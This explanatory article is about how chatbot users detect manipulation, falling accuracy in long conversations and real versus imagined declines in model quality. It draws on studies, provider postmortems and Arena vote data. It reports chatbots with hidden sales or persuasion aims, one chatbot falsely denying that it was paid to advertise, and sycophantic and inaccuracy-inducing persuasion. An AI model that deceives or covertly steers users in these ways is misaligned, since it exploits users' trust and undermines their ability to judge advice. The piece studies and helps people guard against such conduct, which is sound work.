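People do much better when their only task is to look for manipulation. For *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote both sides of conversations in which a chatbot advises someone about a purchase, a personal decision or a political question. Seven paid readers first passed a test on the definitions of tactics such as gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment) and peer pressure, then judged whether the chatbot was manipulative.

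The readers saw manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the researchers had requested a specific tactic, and in 10% of those where the chatbot was only supposed to be helpful, which gives a d′ of about 2.3. When the instruction was to be persuasive, with no mention of manipulation, they still saw it in 75%, for a d′ of nearly 2.

The last figure is most comparable to the result for the strongly persuasive bookseller, which only 22.3% of shoppers reported as biased. Both groups had a false alarm rate of about 10%, so the readers were far better at telling the two kinds of conversation apart, not just more willing to report bias.

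The difference is partly in the material, since the chatbots in *ChatbotManip* often used heavy-handed tactics, whereas much of the bookseller's persuasion consisted of leaving things out. But Salvi and colleagues' analysis of their own transcripts suggests that the reader's situation matters too. Two researchers coded a sample of book descriptions for persuasive techniques and agreed closely. Language models using the same definitions found overdone praise in almost every sponsored description, so signs of bias had been visible to the shoppers. Besides their training, the coders had the advantage of being able to check the chatbot's words against the original catalogue entry.

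Several things probably explain why a reader notices more than a user. The reader knows that some conversations are manipulative, so the truth default no longer applies. They also have names for what they are looking for and have read helpful conversations for comparison. Most importantly, looking for manipulation is their only task, while a user is trying to find a book or settle a quarrel and judges each reply by whether it helps with that. The user may also like what the chatbot is saying, which a reader has less reason to do.

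The 34 people whom Shi and colleagues interviewed were in a position between these two. They knew they were judging replies and had a neutral version to compare in each of 11 scenarios, but they were not trained annotators. They readily objected to replies that claimed a false authority, asked for private information, showed a commercial agenda or got in the way of what the user wanted. They were most likely to mistake subtler tactics for normal chatbot behaviour when they focused on the scenario's task, or relied on the AI and doubted their own judgment. Thinking like a user seems to have made them less observant, even with a neutral version to compare.

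### Persuasion by weight of information

In political conversations, a chatbot's most persuasive replies can look like its most informative ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned chatbots different instructions for changing people's minds on political issues. They then compared the number of factual claims each instruction produced with people's opinions afterwards. Instructions that led the chatbot to make more factual claims also tended to change more minds. Tailoring the message to the individual and using a larger model mattered less.

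*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which AI systems persuaded people better than expert human persuaders did, but only matched them when the AI's output was limited. Humans who made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, so this link is probably a general feature of argument that AI systems can exploit because they write so quickly.

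Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods which made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Users can hardly see this happening, because a reply with ten specific claims looks better researched than a reply with three, and checking all ten could take an hour. They are therefore likely to put more trust in a reply that makes many claims, even though the number of claims ought to make them more careful.

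The signs of steering also seem to depend on the subject. The persuasive bookselling chatbots wrote about sponsored books in a slightly less analytical and much more confident style. A user who had learned from the political research to watch for dense facts would have missed this sales talk, while watching for sales talk might not help a user notice persuasion that relies on statistics.

### Is there anything wrong with being persuaded?

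Users may not need to detect all this. If a chatbot gives true and relevant reasons and the user changes their mind, the user has learned something. A chatbot that explains how mint spreads may persuade the gardener not to plant it, and it would be odd to say he wasn't vigilant enough.

This objection is partly right. A change of mind is not in itself evidence of manipulation, and experiments that measure only changes of mind can't distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the two by how the influence works. In rational persuasion, the goals are open and the person can weigh the facts and reasons on offer. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. In their view, manipulation wrongs the person even if nothing bad results. They call this wrong *process harm* and a bad result *outcome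 harm*. Shen and colleagues put more weight on secrecy. For them, a critical feature of manipulation is that the system pursues a goal the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

The same behavior can count as manipulation under one of these definitions but not another. Shen and colleagues gave some of their chatbots hidden aims that were meant to be good for the user, such as encouraging a lonely person while preserving their independence. If such a chatbot used only honest arguments, its aim would still be hidden, but the user would be free to judge the arguments. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is manipulation, but it is much less urgent to detect than an attempt to make the same person dependent on the chatbot.

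The book experiment offers little evidence that persuasion led to worse outcomes. People who used the strongly persuasive chatbot were about as confident that their book suited them as people who used the neutral one (3.79 and 3.84 out of 5), and they were no less likely to keep it. This may be because all five suggestions were good enough.

But the defence assumes that the reasons are true and fairly selected. The political research casts doubt on the truth of the claims, and the booksellers treated rival books unfairly. Their overall comparison could mislead even when each remark about a rival book was accurate. When a chatbot's aim is hidden, users also don't know to discount what it tells them, as they would with a salesman. Some participants gave up their book once they knew what the chatbot had been doing. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people moved towards the promoted options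 even though these were worse by design.

Users need to notice when a chatbot has an undisclosed interest in the answer or has left out information they need to judge for themselves, but they don't need to notice every time it changes their mind.

### Checking whether a chatbot is steering

Asking a chatbot whether it is steering you is an unreliable way to find out. One of Tang and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The participant later complained that it had lied.

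Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, advise people to look for faint disclosure text, to be suspicious of new or little-known brands, and to watch for an abrupt change of intent or tone. Looking for disclosure text takes little effort, but it works only when advertisers disclose. Suspicion of obscure brands makes sense because popular ones are more likely to appear in a model's training data. However, it would not have exposed the advertisements for Coursera and LinkedIn, which people did not recognize as advertisements because the names were familiar. A change of tone may reveal a clumsily inserted advertisement, but users will not see a change if the chatbot promotes the same thing from the start.

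Starting a new conversation helps against sycophancy but is less useful here, because a hidden aim is usually in the instructions that the business gives the model, and these will still be there in the new conversation. The gardener would do better to consult a different company's chatbot or a gardening book. He can ask "what is the cheapest good way to make a raised bed?" without mentioning the kit, since naming it makes the second chatbot more likely to discuss it. If the kit comes up again, it may simply be popular. If he instead finds cheaper options that he had never heard of, he has a good reason to distrust the earlier advice.

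He can also test the comparison by asking the first chatbot to describe the kit and two alternatives at equal length, with the main advantage and main drawback of each. This counters the short, flat descriptions that accounted for much of the booksellers' influence. A chatbot instructed to sell may still answer dishonestly, so he should check at least one of the drawbacks elsewhere.

Nobody has measured how well these checks work, and the experiments may underestimate users' ability to protect themselves. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up online, and Akbulut and colleagues prevented theirs from leaving the browser window. Ordinary users can consult other sources, which is how people often catch human liars. But they will do so only if they become suspicious, and in the book experiment more than three quarters of the people facing strong persuasion reported nothing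 suspicious.

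## Accuracy: noticing that answers have become less reliable

A chatbot can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, even if it has no hidden aim. Instructions to be persuasive and technical faults at the provider can lower accuracy, but much of the loss comes from the conversation itself.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks that models normally receive in a single message into pieces. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A simulated user then supplies the rate, the target and the melting, at most one per message. A model that calculates an answer before the melting is mentioned gets three hours, but the correct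 answer is five.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the facts arrived piece by piece than when they came all at once. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, scores averaged 95% of the original ones, so the new wording explains little of the loss. Scores fell even when the facts were spread over only two messages.

The transcripts suggest how answers become less reliable. Models often gave a complete answer too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. When a later message contradicted an assumption, they tended to patch the old answer instead of starting again, and the answers grew longer and less accurate. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.

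Splitting up the facts mostly hurt reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and treated a model's 90th-percentile score as a good run and its 10th-percentile score as a bad one. Splitting lowered the good-run score by only 16% but more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, to about 50 points out of 100. A user has each conversation only once, so they can't see this gap. A chatbot that handled a complicated request well last week may fail at a similar one today, without any sign of the difference in its replies.

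Some long conversations are less likely to reduce accuracy than others. When each message added two more sentences to translate, the two models tested did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. The gardener's question about slugs is similar, because the chatbot can answer it without knowing much else. His planting calendar is at much greater risk of error because it depends on everything he has said about his garden.

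Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that models misread what the user wants in these conversations rather than losing any ability. The near-normal scores for the single list support this view. A user should therefore be able to recover most of the accuracy by restating everything in one place.

Earlier replies cause errors in real conversations too. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 write new replies at each point in 150 real ChatGPT conversations. Another model then checked the new replies for mistakes and habits carried over from earlier ones. It flagged 104 of the 729 new replies (14%), spread over 59 conversations. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of mapping data and later asked for a different method. The new code included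 a setting that suited only the first method, which created a bug.

When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 flagged cases of the three most common types disappeared. This suggests that the content of the replies caused them, rather than the length of the conversation. But the test is easy to pass, because replacing the replies also removed the errors the model could have repeated.

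### The warehouse test

Laban and colleagues studied short conversations. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tracked accuracy over 100 messages, each of which reported some events and asked a question with one exact answer. One message might report that warehouse B has received 40 crates of part X, and the next might ask how many the warehouse now holds. Other conversations were about budgets, laboratory containers and project deadlines.

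In the ordinary version, the model answered from the full transcript, including its own earlier answers, right or wrong. In the comparison version, it received only the new message and a summary of the current state, such as the stock in each warehouse. A separate program calculated this summary, so it was always correct. Şenol ran 30 conversations per model in each version.

| Model | Full history, messages 1–5 | Full history, messages 6–20 | Full history, messages 21–100 | Verified summary, messages 21–100 |
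|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within roughly twenty messages. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because Şenol kept the questions easy throughout some of the conversations. In those, accuracy after message 20 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with the summary.

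The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of a summary, because the one tested supplied correct totals, and a summary written by the chatbot would probably contain mistakes. The tested summary also shortened the text and removed the model's earlier replies, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these three changes helped most.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the earlier replies. Three models solved 48 split-up maths problems with and without their previous replies in view. Removing the replies raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 69% to 90% and Mistral-7B's from 6% to 35%. Llama-4 Scout's rose from 85% to 96%, which could be chance.

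### What hardly changed while accuracy collapsed

Şenol also calculated several measures of quality that don't require knowing the right answer. *Consistency* is how often repeated answers to the same question, given the same conversation, agree. *Coherence* is the absence of contradictions between consecutive reasoning steps. *Stability* is how similar the wording of the repeated replies is. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini's scores changed as follows.

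| Measure (0 to 1) | Messages 1–5 | Messages 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

By the end of the conversation, two answers to the same question agreed 64% of the time, although only 8% of answers were correct. A wrong total early on would produce this pattern, because a model that has recorded 30 crates instead of 40 can add and subtract perfectly from then on and still get every answer wrong. A user who presses "regenerate" and gets the same number again has therefore learned very little about whether it is correct.

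Software that monitored these measures did not give reliable early warning either. Şenol tried five standard methods for detecting a change in a series of measurements, aiming to limit false alarms to 5% of unchanged conversations. With the full history, accuracy began falling almost from the first message, so the software had no period of normal accuracy to use as a baseline.

The monitors had an easier job in the conversations with verified summaries, since accuracy there fell only when Şenol made the questions harder. One rule, developed on GPT-4o-mini, raised an alarm when coherence dropped. With Gemma, it caught 16 of 18 changed conversations and wrongly flagged 3 of 12 unchanged ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. With Llama, it caught 11 of 18 but wrongly flagged 6 of 12, a d′ of only 0.3. The samples are small, but a warning that works for one model and barely works for another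 is not reliable.

Declines in accuracy are hard to notice partly because small ones are easily confused with bad luck, even by a user who can mark every answer. Suppose a chatbot is normally right 80% of the time and the user looks at its last 20 answers. Accuracy must fall by at least 24 percentage points for the user to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Pooling 18 conversations lowers this threshold to about 5 points, so a provider could detect declines too small for a single user to detect reliably.

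### Newer and larger models

The models in the warehouse test are older and smaller than today's best. Şenol left out a somewhat stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, because it answered even the hardest single questions too well. The accuracy of better models might therefore take much longer to collapse, or might not collapse at all.

Two studies tested more recent models on shorter conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who revealed facts gradually, corrected themselves and moved from one task to a related one. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 414 tasks one fact at a time. Both studies used problems from the same collection of school maths as Laban and colleagues, so the results for those problems can be compared.

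| Model and conversation | Everything in one message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, facts one at a time (Laban and colleagues) | 91.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5, facts over three messages (Tack and colleagues) | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.5, with corrections and changes of task (Tack and colleagues) | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, facts one at a time (Chen and colleagues) | 95.2% | 76.7% |
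| Claude Sonnet 5, facts one at a time (Chen and colleagues) | 95.2% | 65.1% |

Newer models clearly still lose accuracy, but the studies disagree about how much. One likely reason is that Tack and colleagues' gradual conversations had only three messages, while the other two teams split the problems into more pieces. Chen and colleagues' test may also exaggerate the loss. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on its database tasks despite large differences in ability, so something in the test may have limited their scores.

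How much accuracy falls also depends on the task. On programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how well assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 was almost stable while the open models declined more. But in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. Some of that drop may be because follow-up questions are harder. Letting a model look up documents improves its answers, but they still get worse over several messages, according to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026). None of these studies included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

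Chen and colleagues also found that a model can become less accurate when a user raises an idea and then rejects it. In one of their problems, a chef buys four bags of onions. The user suggests making it two, then tells the model to ignore the suggestion. Rejected suggestions like this lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 47.4%, and the rejected detail appeared in about 60% of the resulting wrong answers. Even harmless clarifying questions lowered accuracy by about four points.

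This could explain the gardener's faulty calendar. Suppose he had asked about buying a heated greenhouse, which would let him plant tomatoes in April, and then decided it was too expensive. If the chatbot kept treating the greenhouse as part of the plan, it would produce a calendar that made sense only for a gardener who had one.

### How people judge whether an answer is right

Users who can't check a chatbot's answers have to judge them by how the answers read. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied this with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated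 from the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers.

People overestimated how often the models were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was, so the explanations left out useful information. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers had the explanations open with words of doubt or certainty that matched the models' internal confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

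The study's design partly explains the overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50–63% of the answers were right, and anyone used to more accurate answers would have guessed too high. But the design doesn't explain why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

A chatty style can also make false information more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People found the information more credible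 when the chatbot was more conversational.

The researchers also varied the help people got with checking the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button before continuing, which checked the answer against evidence. A third group could choose whether to click the button, and the rest had no help. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. The icon alone made no difference, and trust fell only among people who clicked.

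Those who chose to click may have been suspicious already, so the check may not fully explain their lower trust. Every answer was also false, which made less trust the right response every time. The experiment therefore can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or only makes them more doubtful in general.

A pleasant manner isn't a sign of accuracy either. Users were about as satisfied with Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic chatbot as with the ordinary one, although the sycophantic one gave far fewer right answers under pressure. Sycophancy involves more than warmth, so this doesn't prove that a friendly tone by itself causes errors.

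### When users do catch errors

Users are best placed to catch an error when they have something other than the reply to judge by, most obviously knowledge of the subject. A gardener who has lost tomatoes to frost would immediately see the problem with an April planting date. Steyvers and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that were hard for anyone without specialist training, so most participants had only the explanation to judge by.

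People can also discover some faults when they use an answer, such as when code crashes or a total doesn't match the receipt. These signs aren't always dependable, because people may blame themselves instead of the chatbot, as several of Bo and colleagues' students did. Some faulty code also runs without an error message, as might happen when it includes a setting left over from a different method.

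Users can notice a contradiction if they remember the earlier answer or scroll back to it. The gardener could catch the April date this way, because the chatbot had earlier told him to wait until the middle of May. But a chatbot may repeat a wrong figure consistently, and comparing its answers won't reveal that error.

Checking the details behind an answer may work better than judging its conclusion. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a woman puts half of her $2,400 paycheck into retirement savings and spends 20% of the paycheck on her car. The user then changes the 20% to 21%, which should leave $696, but Claude Sonnet 5 replies that $720 is left. That figure looks plausible, but the reply also lists the car payment as 20%, the number the user had just changed.

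Some users notice that answers get worse in long conversations. Huang and colleagues quote one who found ChatGPT's answers becoming "less precise, more repetitive, and sometimes subtly wrong". Laban and colleagues mention users of Cursor, a programming tool, who advise starting new conversations as often as possible. Such posts have the same limits as the complaints about model swaps.

### Checking an answer that matters

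When a decision depends on an answer from a long conversation, the user should first restate the facts in a new conversation, with any memory of past chats turned off. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot to summarize everything the user has told it, then pasting that summary into the new conversation. The user should read the summary before pasting it, because it may include the chatbot's own assumptions or ideas that the user rejected. The gardener's summary might give his location, the crops he wants and the space he has, and leave out the greenhouse.

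Restating the facts in the same conversation helps less than starting a new conversation with them. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the facts arrived one at a time, 76.6% when a final message repeated them all, and 90.9% when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation.

The user can then compare the new answer with the old one. Şenol's 48 maths problems give a rough idea of how well this works. Each of the three models answered them with and without its earlier replies in view. With the replies in view, the models gave 67 wrong answers. In 34 of these cases, the answer without the replies was right, so a comparison would have exposed at least half of the errors. Of the 77 answers that were right with the replies in view, 5 were wrong without them, a false alarm rate of 6%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5, but the models were older and the problems were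 all of one kind.

If the two answers differ, the new one is more likely to be right. In Şenol's experiment, exactly one of the two answers was right in 39 cases, and in 34 of those it was the one given without the earlier replies. Finding the detail on which the answers disagree, such as the date of the last frost, is still useful because it may show which answer is right.

If the answers agree, both may still be wrong, as happened in up to 33 of Şenol's cases. The same model can make the same mistake twice, and it can't account for a fact the user forgot to mention in both conversations. So the user should also check the claim their decision depends on against a source outside the chat. The gardener only needs to check the usual date of the last frost where he lives, with a weather service or an experienced neighbour, before he puts the tomatoes out.

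## False alarms: testing whether the chatbot changed or the user's standard did

After a run of poor answers, a user may conclude that the chatbot has got worse. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied making significant changes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Providers have since confirmed some such complaints. But people can also become harder to please while the chatbot stays the same, and the two situations feel alike to the user.

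### Complaints that were right

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began reporting worse answers. The company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until near the end of the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the reports to three faults in the systems that run its models. From 5 August, one fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The other two faults, introduced in late August, interfered with how the software picked each next word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer.

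Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User reports also conflicted, since many users were still getting normal answers.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three separate changes.

| Introduced | Change | Effect | Undone |
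|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium, to reduce delays | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug: once a session had stood idle for over an hour, the software discarded Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn instead of once | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to write less, with a usual limit of 100 words for final replies | Worse code | 20 April |

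Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March. It says that at first they were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, and in one of them the instruction to write less lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults because users sent in reports or posted reproducible examples.

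A company investigating itself may leave things out, but it has little reason to invent embarrassing faults. So the two postmortems are good evidence that many users had noticed real ones. They don't show that every complaint was right, or how many affected users noticed nothing.

Users were less successful at working out what had changed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis of Claude Code's work that appears to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Laurenzo found that from late February into early March the tool had begun editing files after reading less of the surrounding code, and she linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading some of the data, because Anthropic had only stopped displaying the full reasoning. The company later confirmed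 that it had cut the default effort on 4 March, too late to explain a change that started in February. Other users suspected Anthropic of weakening its models to save computing power, which it denies.

Hiding the reasoning could by itself have caused some complaints. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that another member of the Claude Code team accepted that changes in presentation affect how well users think the tool performs.

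*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had a team spend a week investigating complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in autumn 2025. The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People had also changed how they used Codex. They were connecting more outside tools to it, and a growing share of sessions relied on a feature that replaces the earlier conversation with a summary when space runs out. Tests confirmed that performance fell as these summaries accumulated. Many of those who complained may have been right that their results were worse, even though the model had not changed.

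### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

To find out whether people's standards rise, researchers need a product that stays the same for months and judges who don't know which product they are judging. Chatbot Arena, a public website, provided both. A visitor writes a message, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1,260,967 of these votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed unchanged.

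For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain a vote with a simple model. The voter sees two answers of perceived quality a and b and has an acceptance threshold r, which is the lowest quality they will put up with. They vote "both are bad" when

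max(a, b) < r

and otherwise tend to choose the better answer. Suppose the answers seem worth 6 and 7 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the second. If that voter's threshold later rises to 8, they reject both, although they still think the second is better.

The formula allows three explanations for the rise. Voters may have raised their thresholds, or they may have looked more closely and found more flaws, which lowers a and b. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count both as becoming pickier. The third is that the answers really got worse, because people asked harder questions, the companies ran the models differently or the website changed. The researchers tested each of these causes by recalculating the trend where that cause should have had less influence or none.

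| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy questions in English, asked in a single message | 1.30 |
| Only dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
| Only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Only the trend between one change to the web page and the next | 1.03 |
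| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |

The rise remained in every check. A change in who was voting can't fully explain it, because individual voters also became harsher. Newcomers who arrived later were harsher on their first vote, by 1.25 points per month, presumably because they had picked up higher standards from better AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make voters harsher, so any effect of experience must build slowly.

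People's rankings of the models were much steadier. In votes that chose a winner, the stronger model won about two thirds of the time. During 2024, the estimated change in this share was 0.00 points per month, with a margin of error of about 0.25. The share had fallen in the first months of the study, starting in May 2023, but there were few votes in that period.

The argument is weakest on the questions, because the records include difficulty labels but not the text. People may have learned to ask trickier questions in ways the labels don't capture. Analyzing only frequently repeated messages would have been the best check. It gave a similar rise of 1.61 points, but there were too few votes to rule out no rise at all. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculate that, depending on the assumptions, unrecorded differences between questions would have to matter 3 to 36 times as much as the recorded ones to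 explain the trend away. Most of the change was therefore probably in the voters.

Voters never said that a model had declined, and they didn't know which models they were judging. The study therefore shows how false alarms could arise but doesn't measure how often they do. Someone whose standard has risen will find more of a chatbot's answers unacceptable and can easily mistake this for a decline in the chatbot.

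Complaints can rise suddenly even when the chatbot has not changed. In the Arena data, "both are bad" votes on frozen models jumped by 8.7 points on 7 August 2024, as traffic to the site surged. A crowd of new voters may have been enough to cause the jump. Treating a sudden increase as a sign of a fault, and a slow one as a sign of rising standards, is therefore reasonable only as a first guess.

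### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A test with right and wrong answers avoids the problem of rising standards, but it can still mislead. In the best-known early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4 at first had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. The share of right answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to an article on the Genetic Literacy Project's website. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become stupider.

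*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports the results of adding 500 composite (non-prime) numbers to a test of whether GPT-4 could identify primes. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. GPT-4 had switched from one guess to the opposite one rather than lost an ability to test for primes.

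Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their test to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is weaker evidence of lost ability than it looks, because someone who checked only the last digit would also score about 84%. In the range they used, roughly two thirds of composites end in an even digit or 5, and no primes do. AI as Normal Technology had left such easy numbers out.

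The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, even when asked to, and its average reply fell from 638 characters to 4. Meanwhile, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

The change in behaviour still mattered. AI as Normal Technology accepts that knowing the ability remains hardly helps a user whose usual way of asking has stopped working. But that user may be able to fix the problem by rewording the request.

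Refusals can now also be mistaken for a drop in accuracy. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals and answers in the wrong format separately from wrong answers helps testers avoid this mistake.

### How often an alarm is right

Even without any change in standards, most alarms will be false if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose that 5% of conversations contain one, and that users report 22% of those shifts (the hit rate, H) but also report a shift in 10% of unchanged conversations (the false alarm rate, F). These are the rates of the group in the earlier worked example that was slow to complain. In 1,000 conversations, the results would be:

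| | Harmful shift | No shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports a shift | 11 | 95 | 106 |
| User reports nothing | 39 | 855 | 894 |

Only 11 of the 106 alarms, or about 10%, are right. An alarm still doubles the chance that a conversation contains a shift, from 5% to 10%. When nobody complains, the chance falls only slightly, to 4.4%.

Reducing false alarms would help more than noticing more shifts. If users caught every shift but still raised false alarms in 10% of unchanged conversations, 34% of their alarms would be right. If they still caught only 22% of shifts but raised false alarms in just 1% of unchanged conversations, 54% of their alarms would be right.

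The share of alarms that are right also depends heavily on how common the problem is. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak. If H and F were the same and each request were a separate conversation, fewer than 2% of alarms would have been right at first and about 30% at the peak.

A provider counting complaints has the same problem. A shift that affects 5% of conversations would raise the share of users who complain only from 10% to 10.6%. Arena voters' verdicts on unchanged models worsened by nearly three times as much each month. The two measures aren't the same, but the comparison may explain why Anthropic had trouble telling the first reports from normal variation.

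A complaint deserves much more trust if a rise in the user's standard couldn't explain it, as when Thai characters appear in an English sentence. "It feels less intelligent" could describe a fault, a bad day or a higher standard. Suppose a language-switching bug affects 0.25% of conversations, half of the people affected report it, and one in 10,000 unaffected users reports it by mistake. About 93% of the reports would be right, even though the bug is twenty times rarer than the shift in the first example.

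### A test with fixed questions

A user can check a vague suspicion by asking the chatbot the same questions before and after the supposed change.

1. While the chatbot still seems normal, write questions like the ones you usually ask, each with an answer you can check. Vary the right answers so that a habit such as always saying "no" would score badly.
2. Ask each question in a fresh conversation, with memory and personal instructions turned off. Save the answers, along with the date, the model's name and the settings.
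3. Repeat some questions on different days, to learn how much the answers vary anyway.
4. When you suspect a decline, ask the same questions in the same words and with the same settings. Mark both sets of answers by the same rules.
5. For tone or helpfulness, have someone else put each old answer next to the new one, in random order and without dates. Choose the better or warmer answer in every pair before finding out which is which.

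The gardener might ask when the last frost usually comes where he lives, and which of his vegetables would survive it. If he compares old and new answers side by side, a rise in his standard would affect both equally. Hiding the dates keeps him from favouring the old answers because he already believes the chatbot has declined. If nothing has changed, he should prefer the new answer about half the time. With 20 pairs, chance alone would lead him to favour the same side, old or new, 15 or more times in less than 5% of such tests.

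Comparing a chatbot's test scores over time can mislead if the questions change. In April 2026, the benchmark BridgeBench appeared to show that the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. According to BeInCrypto, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft objected that the first test had used 6 tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks they shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Claude Code did have faults that spring, but this comparison was not evidence of them.

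A user who has saved no questions can take the first checkable one from each old conversation. This avoids favoring questions that got the most impressive answers. Some of those answers were lucky, so a second attempt would probably look worse even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

The main cost is the number of questions. If p is the accuracy before the change, q the accuracy after it and m the average of the two, the number needed each time is

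n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference by chance to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 90% to 70%, n is 62.

| Fall in accuracy | Questions before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 20 |
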